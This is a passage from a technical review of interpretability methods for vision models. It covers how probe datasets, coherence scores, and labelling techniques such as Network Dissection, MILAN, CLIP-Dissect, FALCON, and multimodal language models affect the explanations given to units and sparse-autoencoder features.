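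Such units might be polysemantic, with each collection revealing one of their meanings. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 units matched both of their labels at Network Dissection's minimum score of 0.04. They suspect that the labels differ because the collections differ. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images (about 1,200) but 0.5% of ADE20k images (about 100). Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

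They also estimated how well each collection represents the network's training images. They replaced the network's final layer with one trained only on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The modified network agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images, so an explanation built from either collection is likely to miss part of what the network does.

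*CLIP-Dissect* tests its labelling method on the outputs of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, where the correct label for each output is the name of its class. Given the 1,000 class names as candidate labels, the method labelled 95.0% of the outputs correctly when the probe dataset was the ImageNet validation set, 70.5% when it was Broden, and 46.2% when it was CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes.

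The CIFAR-100 result also shows that a property can receive the right label without appearing in any probe image. According to *CLIP-Dissect*, CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet the method correctly named 46 of 118 dog breeds and 22 of 59 bird species. It picks the name whose CLIP similarities to the probe images best follow the unit's values, and it identified the output for the little blue heron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. Requiring a minimum number of strongly activating images could therefore reject some units that the method can label. But the method named fewer than 40% of the dogs and of the birds correctly, and class outputs are an easy case because each has exactly one correct name.

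Even small changes to the images can alter a label. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) reports that adding faint random noise to 60% of the probe images changed about 10% of Network Dissection's labels and about 25% of MILAN's. Deliberately corrupting fewer than 10% of the images changed the labels of more than 80% of units in the higher layers.

Explanations of units in language models also depend on the probe data. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a unit whose most strongly activating sentences suggested a different meaning in each of three collections of text, and recommends testing every explanation on several datasets. Kalibhat and colleagues found that, for several DINO units, the strongly activating images in a second image collection, STL-10, closely resembled those from ImageNet and fitted most of the labels. They give examples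 but no success rate, so their check does not show how often labels carry over to other datasets.

Ramaswamy et al. and Kalibhat et al. both recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. The seven ResNet-50 models were all trained on ImageNet, so its validation set was a natural choice. That set is much less representative of the Instagram images used to train DINOv3, so a low share of passing units in that model could simply be due to relevant images missing from the validation set.

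## Whether the images belong together

Some units pass both the activation threshold and the minimum count, yet nobody can say what they respond to. Besides the DINO units for mushrooms and water towers (unit 188) and for rockets and morels (unit 1927), Kalibhat and colleagues describe unit 763, which activates strongly for both fly agarics and underwater corals. They recognised these cases by looking at the images. Rejecting such units automatically requires a score that is high when a unit's strongly activating images resemble one another and low when they don't.

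### Averaging over pairs of images

Kalibhat and colleagues do use such a number, but only for groups of units that exceed the threshold on the same images. They turn the n images into CLIP vectors e₁ to eₙ, each of length 1, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

average similarity = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢ·eⱼ

A group counts as interpretable if this average is above a cut-off γ. The paper gives no value for γ, although the number of interpretable groups depends on it. The sum also includes each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1, so the formula favours small groups. If different images have an average similarity of 0.6, the formula gives 0.64 for 11 images but 0.60 for 200. Leaving out the self-comparisons and dividing by n(n − 1) would remove this bias.

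Even the corrected average is poor at detecting polysemantic features. Suppose two photographs of mushrooms have a similarity of 0.9, as do two photographs of water towers, while a mushroom and a water tower have a similarity of 0.5. A feature whose images are half mushrooms and half water towers averages about 0.70. If only one image in ten shows a water tower, the average is 0.83, close to the 0.90 of a pure mushroom feature. The feature for things that come in pairs, such as cherries and headlights, might average 0.55. A cut-off of 0.65 would accept both mixed features and reject the pairs feature, even though it has a simple name. Looking at the individual similarities would help, because those of the mixed features cluster around 0.9 and 0.5.

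### Weighting images by activation

The average over pairs also requires someone to decide which images count as strongly activating. The Monosemanticity Score, proposed in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoids this decision by using the whole probe dataset and giving more weight to images on which the feature is high. It first rescales the feature's values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The weight of a pair of images is the product of their two rescaled values, aᵢaⱼ, so a pair counts fully only if both images activate the feature strongly. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two images, the weighted average is

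score = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. The similarities come from a separate image encoder, which acts as the judge. In most of the experiments the judge is DINOv2 and the features come from CLIP.

Suppose a feature has a rescaled value of 1 on one mushroom photograph, 0.8 on another, 0.5 on a water tower and 0 on everything else. The three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1.7. With the similarities from the earlier example, the score is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 1.7 = 0.69. The table compares this score with the results of other ways of averaging the same three similarities.

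| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average over the three pairs | 0.63 |
| Plain average including self-comparisons | 0.76 |
| Weighted sum divided by total weight | 0.69 |
| Weighted sum divided by number of pairs, 10 probe images | 0.026 |
| Weighted sum divided by number of pairs, 100 probe images | 0.00024 |

The last two rows matter because the formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, N(N − 1), instead of the total weight. Adding images on which the feature is zero then lowers the score, even if the same images activate it. By that formula, a feature active on 100 of 50,000 images could score at most 0.000004, and no feature could score 1.00, because the rescaling always sets at least one image to 0. Yet the paper reports scores of 1.00 for the best features of its widest SAEs. The published scores therefore almost certainly come from a version that divides by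 the total weight, which also fits the paper's description of the score as a weighted average.

Dividing by the total weight creates a different problem for units that are rarely near their minimum. Suppose a unit's rescaled value is 1 on 50 pineapple photographs and about 0.5 on nearly all of the other 49,950 images. Pairs of pineapple photographs make up only 0.0004% of the total weight, so the score is almost the same as the average similarity of two random images. An SAE feature that is 1 on the same 50 photographs and 0 elsewhere gets a very different score, the average similarity of two pineapple photographs, even though the same images strongly activate both.

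CLIP's ordinary units seem to be affected in this way. When similarity is measured with DINOv2, they average 0.0135 in every layer tested, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, and even the best of them rounds to 0.01. We would expect such uniform scores if each one simply reflected the average similarity of the whole dataset. The best SAE features in the same layers score between 0.57 and 1.00. This gap is strong evidence that SAE features respond more selectively, but it doesn't establish how similar an ordinary unit's top 16 images are.

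The score also doesn't require a minimum number of images, so a feature that is active on only two photographs scores close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 or slightly below if they are unrelated. This may be why the highest and lowest scores move further apart as SAEs get wider. For one type of SAE trained on CLIP's last layer, scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.82 when the SAE had as many features as the layer has units, and from −0.12 to 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. The average fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.13. The paper's main table lists only the highest score for each SAE, which makes the widest ones look best.

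### Do people agree with the score?

The same paper compared the score with human judgement on 1,000 pairs of features. For each pair, three crowdworkers saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each feature and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score for 79% of pairs. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but over 90% for the largest differences.

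The researchers chose the pairs so that small and large differences in score were about equally common, up to a difference of 0.9. In practice, most differences are smaller. In one of the SAEs with the highest average, features scored 0.23 on average with a standard deviation of 0.19, so two random features would typically differ by about 0.2. When the difference was between 0.1 and 0.3, people agreed with the score on 66% to 71% of pairs. The score is therefore good at separating very coherent features from incoherent ones, but much less reliable for ranking features in the middle. The participants also never had to name what the images shared or predict a feature's response to a new image, so the result supports only the weakest of the three claims behind "interpretable".

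Measuring similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2 barely affected agreement with people, but it raised the scores. Ordinary units averaged 0.48 instead of 0.0135, because CLIP gives even unrelated photographs fairly high similarity scores. The SAE features averaged 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject most of them with DINOv2 but accept most of them with CLIP. The scores are more comparable when expressed as a percentage of the distance from the ordinary-unit average to 1. On this scale, the SAE features score 22% with DINOv2 and 27% with CLIP.

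### Can activation statistics replace a judge?

Computing coherence requires a second model. A simpler method would use only a feature's activation values to predict whether it is interpretable, for example by measuring how often it is active. A rarely active feature might respond to something specific, which people should find easier to recognise.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on 767 units from nine models. They showed people nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, and asked which of two further images would activate it more. Each unit's share of correct answers was its interpretability score. The nine models had similar average scores, about 80%, but units within a model differed considerably.

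Zimmermann and colleagues measured a unit's sparseness in two ways: the share of positions where its value was zero or below, and the share of images where its entire activation map was zero or below. Neither measure was strongly related to the interpretability score. They also used the local contrast of the activation maps to test whether units with sharply localised responses were easier to understand. The rank correlations for the different models were between −0.24 and 0.14. With 30 responses per unit, each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which could hide a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

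Sparsity does seem to help in SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the average Monosemanticity Score rose from 0.07 to 0.37 as the number of features allowed per image fell from 50 to 1:

| Active features per image | Average score | Variation in the representation that the SAE reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
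| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of sparsity. An SAE limited to one feature per image has to sort the images into groups. It reconstructs them best when the images in each group have similar representations, so training makes each feature's images alike. The units that Zimmermann and colleagues studied were not trained this way. A unit can be inactive on 99% of images and still respond to both mushrooms and water towers, while a unit for blue sky is active on many images but easy to understand.

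The SAE experiment measured how similar images are, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether people could predict a response. Part of the increase in the SAE scores may also come from the scoring method, which pulls dense features (those active on many images at moderate strength) towards the dataset average.

High activation isn't a reliable sign that a feature's images are coherent either, as DINO's units 188, 763 and 1927 show. Researchers can use frequency and strength to judge whether there is enough evidence to examine a feature, but not whether its images belong together.

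### How SAE metrics compare with one another

If several measures captured the same underlying quality, they should rise and fall together. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this with three types of SAE, three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer, ViT) and three image collections, which gives 27 combinations. For each combination they calculated seven measures:

- the share of features that are active
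- how accurately the SAE reconstructs the representation
- how far the learned directions lie from real patch vectors
- how similar the two most similar directions are (they call this "coherence", but it has nothing to do with images)
- the share of feature pairs that are ever active on the same image
- the average Monosemanticity Score
- the average Autointerpretability Score, which measures how well a language model predicts a feature's activations from a description

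Of the 21 possible pairs of measures, only three had a correlation stronger than ±0.6. These were the three pairs formed by the share of active features, the distance from real vectors and the similarity of directions. Two of the correlations had the opposite sign to what Chiaburu and colleagues expected. For example, sparser SAEs had more similar directions, although in the theory behind SAEs, sparse codes are supposed to go together with clearly separated directions. Neither the Monosemanticity Score nor the Autointerpretability Score correlated strongly with any other measure. The correlation between these two scores, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.33.

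Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind can establish whether SAE features are interpretable. This is sensible, but there are several reasons to doubt that their data show much about image coherence in particular. The most important is that their formula for the Monosemanticity Score divides by the number of pairs, so the score should fall as features become sparser, whatever their images look like, and it does. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of vision model and image collection. "Vanilla" is the simplest SAE, and matching pursuit selects one direction, subtracts it and repeats this 100 times.

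| Type of SAE | Share of features active | Monosemanticity Score | Autointerpretability Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Matching pursuit has the lowest Monosemanticity Score in all nine combinations. On the prediction-based score, TopK is lowest in all nine, and matching pursuit beats the vanilla SAE in six. The same problem with the formula could explain why Chiaburu and colleagues found higher Monosemanticity Scores for DINOv2's original units than for SAE features in all four layers they examined. The original paper found the reverse for CLIP.

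Chiaburu and colleagues also used a different judge for each model, so that no model judged its own features. ViT judged DINOv2's features, SigLIP judged ViT's, and DINOv2 judged SigLIP's. Judges differ greatly in how similar they rate unrelated images, so part of the variation between models comes from the judges. ViT's features scored highest with every type of SAE and every image collection, but this may simply be because SigLIP gives high similarities.

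The TopK SAEs kept about 2,450 features active for each patch, although a patch vector has at most 768 numbers, so their codes were hardly sparse. In the vanilla SAEs, the similarity of the two closest directions was 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both other models, identical to four decimal places on all three image collections. These values are close to those expected from 12,288 random directions, which suggests that training may hardly have changed the directions. The share of feature pairs ever active on the same image was 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 combinations, so this measure was unlikely to reveal a relationship.

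Even without these problems, comparing 27 averages cannot show whether the more coherent features *within* an SAE are easier to predict. An SAE might have a low average on both scores while its most coherent features are also its most predictable. Researchers who want to screen features by coherence would need a correlation across individual features, with the weights correctly normalised.

### Similarities the judge misses

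An image encoder used as a judge can't detect similarities that its representation doesn't capture, even if a person would notice them at once. This could affect comparisons between layers. In CLIP, with DINOv2 as the judge and SAEs of the same type and relative width, SAE features from layer 11 scored 0.05 on average and those from layer 22 scored 0.23. The earlier features may really be less coherent, but DINOv2 may also not capture what their images have in common. Kalibhat and colleagues observed that early units of a ResNet-50 respond to colours and geometric patterns, and a judge that mainly groups images by the objects in them would give a low score to a feature that responds consistently to diagonal stripes.

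Coherence measures also favour narrow features over broad ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* includes an experiment with iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things sorted by species. The experiment used a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the representation from its first few features alone, then from a larger set, and so on. Its first three features averaged 0.06 on the Monosemanticity Score, and the last and largest group averaged 0.24. Images that strongly activated a feature in the last group also belonged to more closely related species. A feature for all plants has a clear meaning, but its images vary more than those of a feature for orchids, so it gets a lower score.

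Comparing whole images works poorly when a feature responds to only a small part of each one. Chiaburu and colleagues trained their SAEs on patches, and one of the features they showed to people responds to tree branches in photographs of birds. The branches may look alike in every picture while the birds, which probably dominate the comparison, are of different species. The Autointerpretability Score compares predicted and actual activations patch by patch, so correct predictions for the branch patches can raise it. This may be another reason the two scores disagree. Comparing only the regions that activate the feature would be fairer, though a tight crop may remove the context that makes a small detail recognisable.

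The opposite error is also possible, because images can be similar for reasons unrelated to the feature, as with the lighthouses. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The images that activate it strongly would mostly show birds, so they would also share beaks, claws, and a background of greenery or blue sky.

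## Turning images into words

Even when the images that strongly activate a feature clearly belong together, someone still has to describe what they share. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers automated this step with four well-known methods. They have since mostly switched to multimodal language models, which take images as input and write text about them. The older methods are still useful for seeing why a feature fails to get a good label, because each uses an explicit formula.

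| Method | Year | What it needs besides the model and probe images | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 2017 | Image regions that people have outlined and named | One term from a fixed list |
| MILAN | 2022 | 60,000 human descriptions of units | A phrase |
| CLIP-Dissect | 2022 | CLIP and a list of candidate words | One word |
| FALCON (the method of Kalibhat and colleagues) | 2023 | CLIP and a large collection of captions | Several words |

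### Network Dissection

Zhou and colleagues begin with the regions where a unit's value is in its top 0.5%. They compare these with the labelled regions in Broden, which has 1,197 labels in all. The score for unit k and label c is called intersection over union:

IoU(k,c) = area that lies in both sets of regions / area that lies in at least one of them

Both areas are totals over all images that have a label of the same kind as c (for example, object or texture). A unit counts as a detector for c if its score exceeds 0.04. If several labels pass this threshold, the unit is assigned the highest-scoring one. To rate a whole layer, Zhou and colleagues count the different labels its units detect, so ten units that detect dogs add only one.

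The 0.5% rule keeps scores down, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. If every image has labels of the relevant kind, the perfect sky unit from the earlier example scores only 0.05, and the perfect lighthouse unit scores 0.02 and fails. For anything that covers 12.5% or more of all positions, even a perfect unit cannot score above 0.04. Zhou and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks, so the counts are better for comparing networks than for estimating the share of units that are interpretable.

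When the method fails, it typically picks a label that is close but wrong, because it has to choose from its list. For example, it labelled an AlexNet unit that people said responded to windows as "chequered", and one that they said responded to horizontal lines as "crosswalk".

### MILAN

MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes its own phrases. They took about 20,000 units from seven networks and showed people the 15 images that activated each unit most strongly, with the responding regions highlighted. Three people per unit described what the regions had in common. These descriptions served to train two networks. One estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe the image set E with the phrase d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any unit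 at all. MILAN generates 50 candidate phrases and chooses the one with the highest value of

log p(d|E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

The second term favours specific phrases. One unit in the paper responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Suppose that "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for this unit's images and 0.05 for units in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.001. With the first term alone, "animals" scores higher, at −2.30 against −2.81. Adding the second term changes the scores to −1.70 and −1.43, so the more specific phrase scores higher. A λ of 1 would give the full mutual information between phrase and images, but it penalises common words such as "the" so heavily that the phrases no longer read like English.

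Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by meaning using a language model, to measure how close the results came to human descriptions. On four networks held out of training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and the caption generator without the second term between 0.27 and 0.34. Newer caption generators trained on the same descriptions scored only slightly higher. *DeViL* (2023) reports averages of 0.381 and 0.382 for two of them, against 0.362 for MILAN.

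MILAN's mistakes are harder to spot than those of methods that choose from a fixed list of labels, because its descriptions are fluent. It called brass instruments "noodle dishes", described a unit for sea life as "similar color patterns", and wrote "athletes" for a unit whose highlighted regions showed the crowd. MILAN often makes such mistakes because its training descriptions lack the thing it has to describe. *CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating textual explanations, identifies the need for a purpose-built dataset of descriptions as MILAN's main limitation.

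### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect assigns a word to a unit without using human descriptions. It first computes the CLIP similarity between every probe image and every candidate word, which for 50,000 images and 20,000 words gives a table of a billion values. It then records the unit's value on each image, averaged over all positions. Finally it picks the word whose column in the table best matches the unit's values.

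The result depends heavily on what "best matches" means. *CLIP-Dissect* compares four formulas by repeating its test on the class outputs of a ResNet-50, with the ImageNet validation set as probe images:

| Matching formula | Outputs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity over all images | 15.9% |
| Mutual information, top 28 images | 87.0% |
| Agreement in rank order | 89.8% |
| Weighted mutual information, top 100 images | 95.0% |

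Cosine similarity probably fails because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The best formula scores a word t by

score(t) = Σ log[1 + w(x)(p(t|x) − 1)] − log p(t)

where the sum runs over the probe images x. Here p(t|x) is the probability CLIP gives to t on image x when it must choose among all the candidates. The weight w(x) falls from 0.998 for the most strongly activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest, which then contribute log 1 = 0. The last term penalises words that fit the images of many units in the layer.

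The label depends mostly on the images at the very top of the list, even though the weights are almost equal. With 20,000 candidates, p(t|x) is usually far below 0.002, and at such values a small increase in p(t|x) raises the score about 15 times as much on the first image as on the hundredth.

On the researchers' hardware, CLIP-Dissect labelled all units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection. The tradeoff is that CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit responds. It labelled a unit that detects stripes "zebra" and a unit that probably detects blue "underwater", and it missed that another unit responds to white backgrounds.

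It also returns a word for every unit, even a meaningless one. *CLIP-Dissect* therefore proposes a minimum score. Two raters judged whether descriptions matched a unit's ten top images (1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe, 0 for no), and the cut-off is the lowest score above which the descriptions average at least 0.75. By this test, 77.8% of units in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels are interpretable, compared with the 0.68% that passed Kalibhat and colleagues' activation test in a network of the same design. However, many descriptions above the cut-off could still be poor, because only their average has to reach 0.75. Descriptions below the cut-off averaged 0.53, so many of those fitted at least partly.

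### FALCON

Kalibhat and colleagues designed FALCON to describe only the part of an image that activates a unit. FALCON uses GradCAM, which estimates from gradients how much each region contributes to the unit's value, and crops every strongly activating image to the regions that contribute most. CLIP then compares each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, and retrieves the five closest captions.

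From these captions FALCON collects the nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives. It drops words that contain digits or special characters and general words such as "photo". Each remaining word w gets a Word Score:

Word Score(w) = (1/n) Σ_q max_p C(w,q,p)

C(w,q,p) is the CLIP similarity between image q and its caption p if the caption contains w, and 0 if it doesn't. Each of the n images contributes the similarity of its most similar caption containing w. The method keeps words that score above 0.08.

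Suppose three images strongly activate a unit, and all show komondors. The best caption for the first image is "komondor dog at a show", with a similarity of 0.38. The captions for the second mention dogs but never the breed, and the best of them has a similarity of 0.33. For the third, "komondor puppy" has a similarity of 0.37 and "shaggy dog" has 0.31.

| Image | Best caption with "dog" | Best caption with "komondor" |
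|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Word Score | 1.02 / 3 = 0.34 | 0.75 / 3 = 0.25 |

Both words pass easily. "Mop" would also pass if it appeared in a single caption for the third image with a similarity of 0.34, because 0.34 / 3 = 0.11. With eleven images, the fewest that Kalibhat and colleagues accept, the same caption would contribute only 0.03 and "mop" would fail. The minimum count therefore protects the labels, as well as the choice of units, from being based on too few images.

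The Word Score mixes two things, how well captions fit and how many images have a caption with the word. In the published komondor example, "white" scores 0.37, "dog" 0.30, "shaggy" 0.29, "coat" 0.26, "komondor" 0.20 and "corded" 0.16. The most exact word comes near the bottom, probably because few captions name the breed. (FALCON later removes "white" and "dog" because they also describe contrast images.)

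The cut-off is low. If the best captions typically match at 0.37, a word passes when it appears with 22% of the images, or three out of eleven. A polysemantic unit can therefore get a plausible list of words. If half its images show mushrooms and half show water towers, and captions match at 0.35, "mushroom" and "tower" both score about 0.18. Readers can't tell from these scores that the two words never describe the same picture.

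Kalibhat and colleagues also tried replacing the retrieved captions with captions written by BLIP-2, a captioning model. They showed crowdworkers the images for 91 features and asked which of the two explanations was better. The workers modestly favored retrieved captions, choosing them 58.12% of the time and the BLIP-2 version 41.8%. With one vote per feature, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, but the paper does not state how many votes there were. Kalibhat and colleagues still call BLIP-2 a practical alternative. They base their case for retrieval more on control than on this preference. Researchers can change the caption collection without retraining anything, and they can easily discard unreliable captions because each image gets several, with similarity scores.

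### Asking a multimodal language model

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, which marks the transition to current practice. The method adds image crops to the probe dataset, generates a description of each strongly activating image, and has a GPT model condense the descriptions into a few candidate labels. An image generator then draws pictures of each candidate, and the method selects the label whose pictures best activate the unit.

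Researchers now commonly skip the separate descriptions and show the images directly to a multimodal model. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe this as the existing approach and compare it with their own method, which adds a feature's direction to the model's internal values. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the image encoders of two multimodal models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. For the existing approach, they showed each model the five images with the highest average activation for a feature and asked it to explain what the images had in common.

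Ferrando and colleagues tested two ways of showing the model that writes the labels where a feature responds. One blacks out every patch where the feature is inactive, and the other lays a heatmap over the whole image. To score the labels, they generated images from them and measured how often such an image activated the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph did. Heatmaps did better for Gemma 3 (79% against 72%) and slightly better for InternVL3 (77.5% against 76.8%). But labels from blacked-out images did better on a second test, in which a segmentation model outlined whatever the label named and the outlines were compared with the active patches for overlap.

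A likely reason is that a heatmap leaves the rest of the scene visible. One feature for branches was labelled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features per model on which the usual labels and those from their own method differed most in overlap. Among these, heatmap prompts produced animal labels for at least 125 features that their own method labelled as background, compared with about 20 for blacked-out images. They chose these features because the labels disagreed, so the counts don't give an error rate for features in general. The counts suggest that hiding the surroundings helps when a feature responds to something unremarkable next to an animal.

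### Which images to show, and how many

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, a workshop paper from Microsoft Research, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) varied these choices systematically. They used three image collections: computer-generated faces, tissue samples from head and neck cancers, and satellite images. They took representations of the faces and satellite images from DINOv3, and representations of the tissue from UNI2, a specialised model. They then trained small SAEs on these representations, with 512 features for DINOv3 and 768 for UNI2. GPT-4.1 labelled each feature using images that activated it and images that did not.

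To score a label, Meissen and colleagues gave it to GPT-4.1 with up to 100 new images on which the feature was active and 100 on which it was not, and asked GPT-4.1 to sort the images into those two groups. The score is F1, which combines the share of GPT-4.1's positive answers that are right with the share of active images it finds. They treat an F1 of 50% as chance level.

| Images shown to GPT-4.1 | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
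|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 48.2% | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| 8 examples | 59.3% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| 24 examples | 60.9% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Drawn from the top 90% of activations | 59.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Drawn from the top 50% | 62.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Drawn from the top 10% | 64.9% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| The very highest activations | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |

A label based on one face was no better than guessing. Most of the improvement came with the first eight examples, though scores kept rising slightly up to 24. Ferrando and colleagues used five images, which is somewhat low by this measure. In their experiment, a larger probe dataset also improved the labels, but the gains were smaller beyond about 15,000 images.

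Surprisingly, the top-ranked images, which most methods use, scored more than 6 percentage points below the best setting on two of the three collections, tissue and satellite images. Meissen and colleagues give the example of a feature for hypochromasia (unusually pale staining), which may activate most strongly on empty slides. These are as pale as possible but don't show what pale tissue looks like. The top-ranked images also tend to be less varied, which makes it harder to tell what is essential to the feature. Picking the most similar images from among the top-ranked ones, as an earlier method did, gave almost the same scores as using the top-ranked images alone.

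This result is partly due to the test, which counted an image as active if the feature was above zero at all. That favored labels derived from the whole range of activations over labels derived from the peak. Only a test with a high threshold could show whether top-ranked images give worse labels for strong responses. Still, the small loss from including weaker activations suggests that weak activations of SAE features often have the same meaning as strong ones, unlike the weakest ranges of the ordinary units that La Rosa and colleagues studied.

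The best prompt layout also varied between image collections. For faces, two grids, one of active and one of inactive images, scored 59.9%, compared with 56.1% for separate images. For tissue and satellite images, separate images scored 1.7 points higher in both cases. Meissen and colleagues suggest that a grid makes faces easy to compare because they are all aligned the same way, whereas position means little in the other two collections. They calculate that differences above 0.6 points for faces are statistically significant, but this accounts only for the random choice of test images. Two entries in their results that appear to describe the same setting differ by a full point, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

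They also tested the procedure on 14 known attributes, such as glasses and beards, for which they trained a detector on DINOv3's representation. The generated labels scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% scored by the attributes' real names. Most were right, but "red lipstick" became "Dark/Black Lipstick" and "dark hair" became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Labels for SAE features from the same faces scored only about 65%. GPT-4.1 is evidently much better at recovering a property that people have already named than at describing what an SAE has found. Meissen and colleagues warn that the score measures consistency rather than correctness, and GPT-4.1 both wrote and tested these labels. However, labels written by Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, and tested by GPT-4.1 showed broadly the same pattern on the faces.

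### What the vocabulary leaves out

A feature can have a clear meaning and still go unexplained because the method has no words for it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit gets a low score if it matches a recognisable property that is missing from Broden. Broden has 584 labels for objects but only 47 for textures and 11 for colours, so a unit that responds to a particular weave or type of bark may well look uninterpretable. A longer list of labels would only partly solve this, because people who wrote their own descriptions of AlexNet's units also had more difficulty with textures than with objects.

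*CLIP-Dissect* shows how much the list matters by varying only the list. The table gives the average similarity, measured by a language model, between the method's labels for a ResNet-50's outputs and the true class names (1 means identical).

| Candidate words | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

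The outputs were equally interpretable in all four cases, but someone who saw only the labels from the 3,000-word list might conclude that many outputs had no clear meaning. Even a longer list of single words couldn't include the name "little blue heron".

Adding the right term helps only if CLIP has learned to associate it with matching images. *CLIP-Dissect* gives astronomical images as an example where its method may not work unless a specialised model replaces CLIP. For chest X-rays, Kalibhat and colleagues suggest using a version of CLIP trained on medical images, with a vocabulary taken from radiology reports.

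FALCON draws on a far larger vocabulary, but its captions come from the web, where people mostly mention what interests them in a picture. It also discards some words that might be needed to describe a feature, including "background", so a unit that responds to blurred backgrounds could not get the obvious label. Because it splits captions into separate words and short phrases, it may also lose the relations between things. "Grass near animals" could become "grass" and "animals", which would equally describe a unit that responds to either.

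A method that can only name objects would badly describe many units whose descriptions need adjectives or prepositions, and these units may be important. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe every unit in a ResNet-18, then deleted units in order of how many adjectives or prepositions their descriptions contained. Accuracy fell faster than when they deleted units at random or by number of nouns. However, units described with adjectives are most common in early layers, where deletions may do more damage anyway, and this could explain the faster drop.

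Multimodal models can write any phrase, so they don't need the fixed list, but a feature still needs a common name. Suppose a feature responds to a sparrow species that differs from its relatives only by a stripe above the eye. A model that has learned the species' name but fails to detect the stripe will write "small brown bird". An ornithologist could supply the correct label, but that label might still do badly in an automated test like the one by Meissen and colleagues, because the model that sorts the new images would also have to detect the stripe.

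## Ruling out properties that merely occur together

As with the striped lighthouses, a label can fit every strongly activating image and still name the wrong property. Checking where the feature is active does not always reveal the right one. Han and colleagues describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair", whose highest activation in one picture falls on an empty patch of floor. They traced that activation backwards through the network and found that it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. Han and colleagues also inspected 100 SAE features per layer by hand. In layer 22, about 14% were most active somewhere other than the part of the image that caused the activation. Such features were rare before layer 9. To test the tracing method, they started from a blank image and added patches in order of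 estimated contribution. The feature's activation recovered faster than when they added the most active patches first.

Even a correctly highlighted region usually has several properties. A bird's tail, for example, has a colour, a shape and a pose, and the feature may respond to only one of them. Researchers can separate these properties by finding photographs that show some without the others, or by changing the feature inside the model and observing the effect.

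### FALCON's contrast images

Kalibhat and colleagues search the probe dataset for images that the model represents almost like the strongly activating ones, except that the unit in question is low. Image j is a contrast image for unit i if it meets two conditions:

h(j,i) < the unit's mean over all probe images

h(j,−i) · μ ≥ 0.7

Here h(j,−i) is the representation of image j with unit i left out, and μ is the average of these shortened representations over the strongly activating images. FALCON then finds words for the contrast images as before, but uses whole photographs instead of crops. It discards any word that describes both sets.

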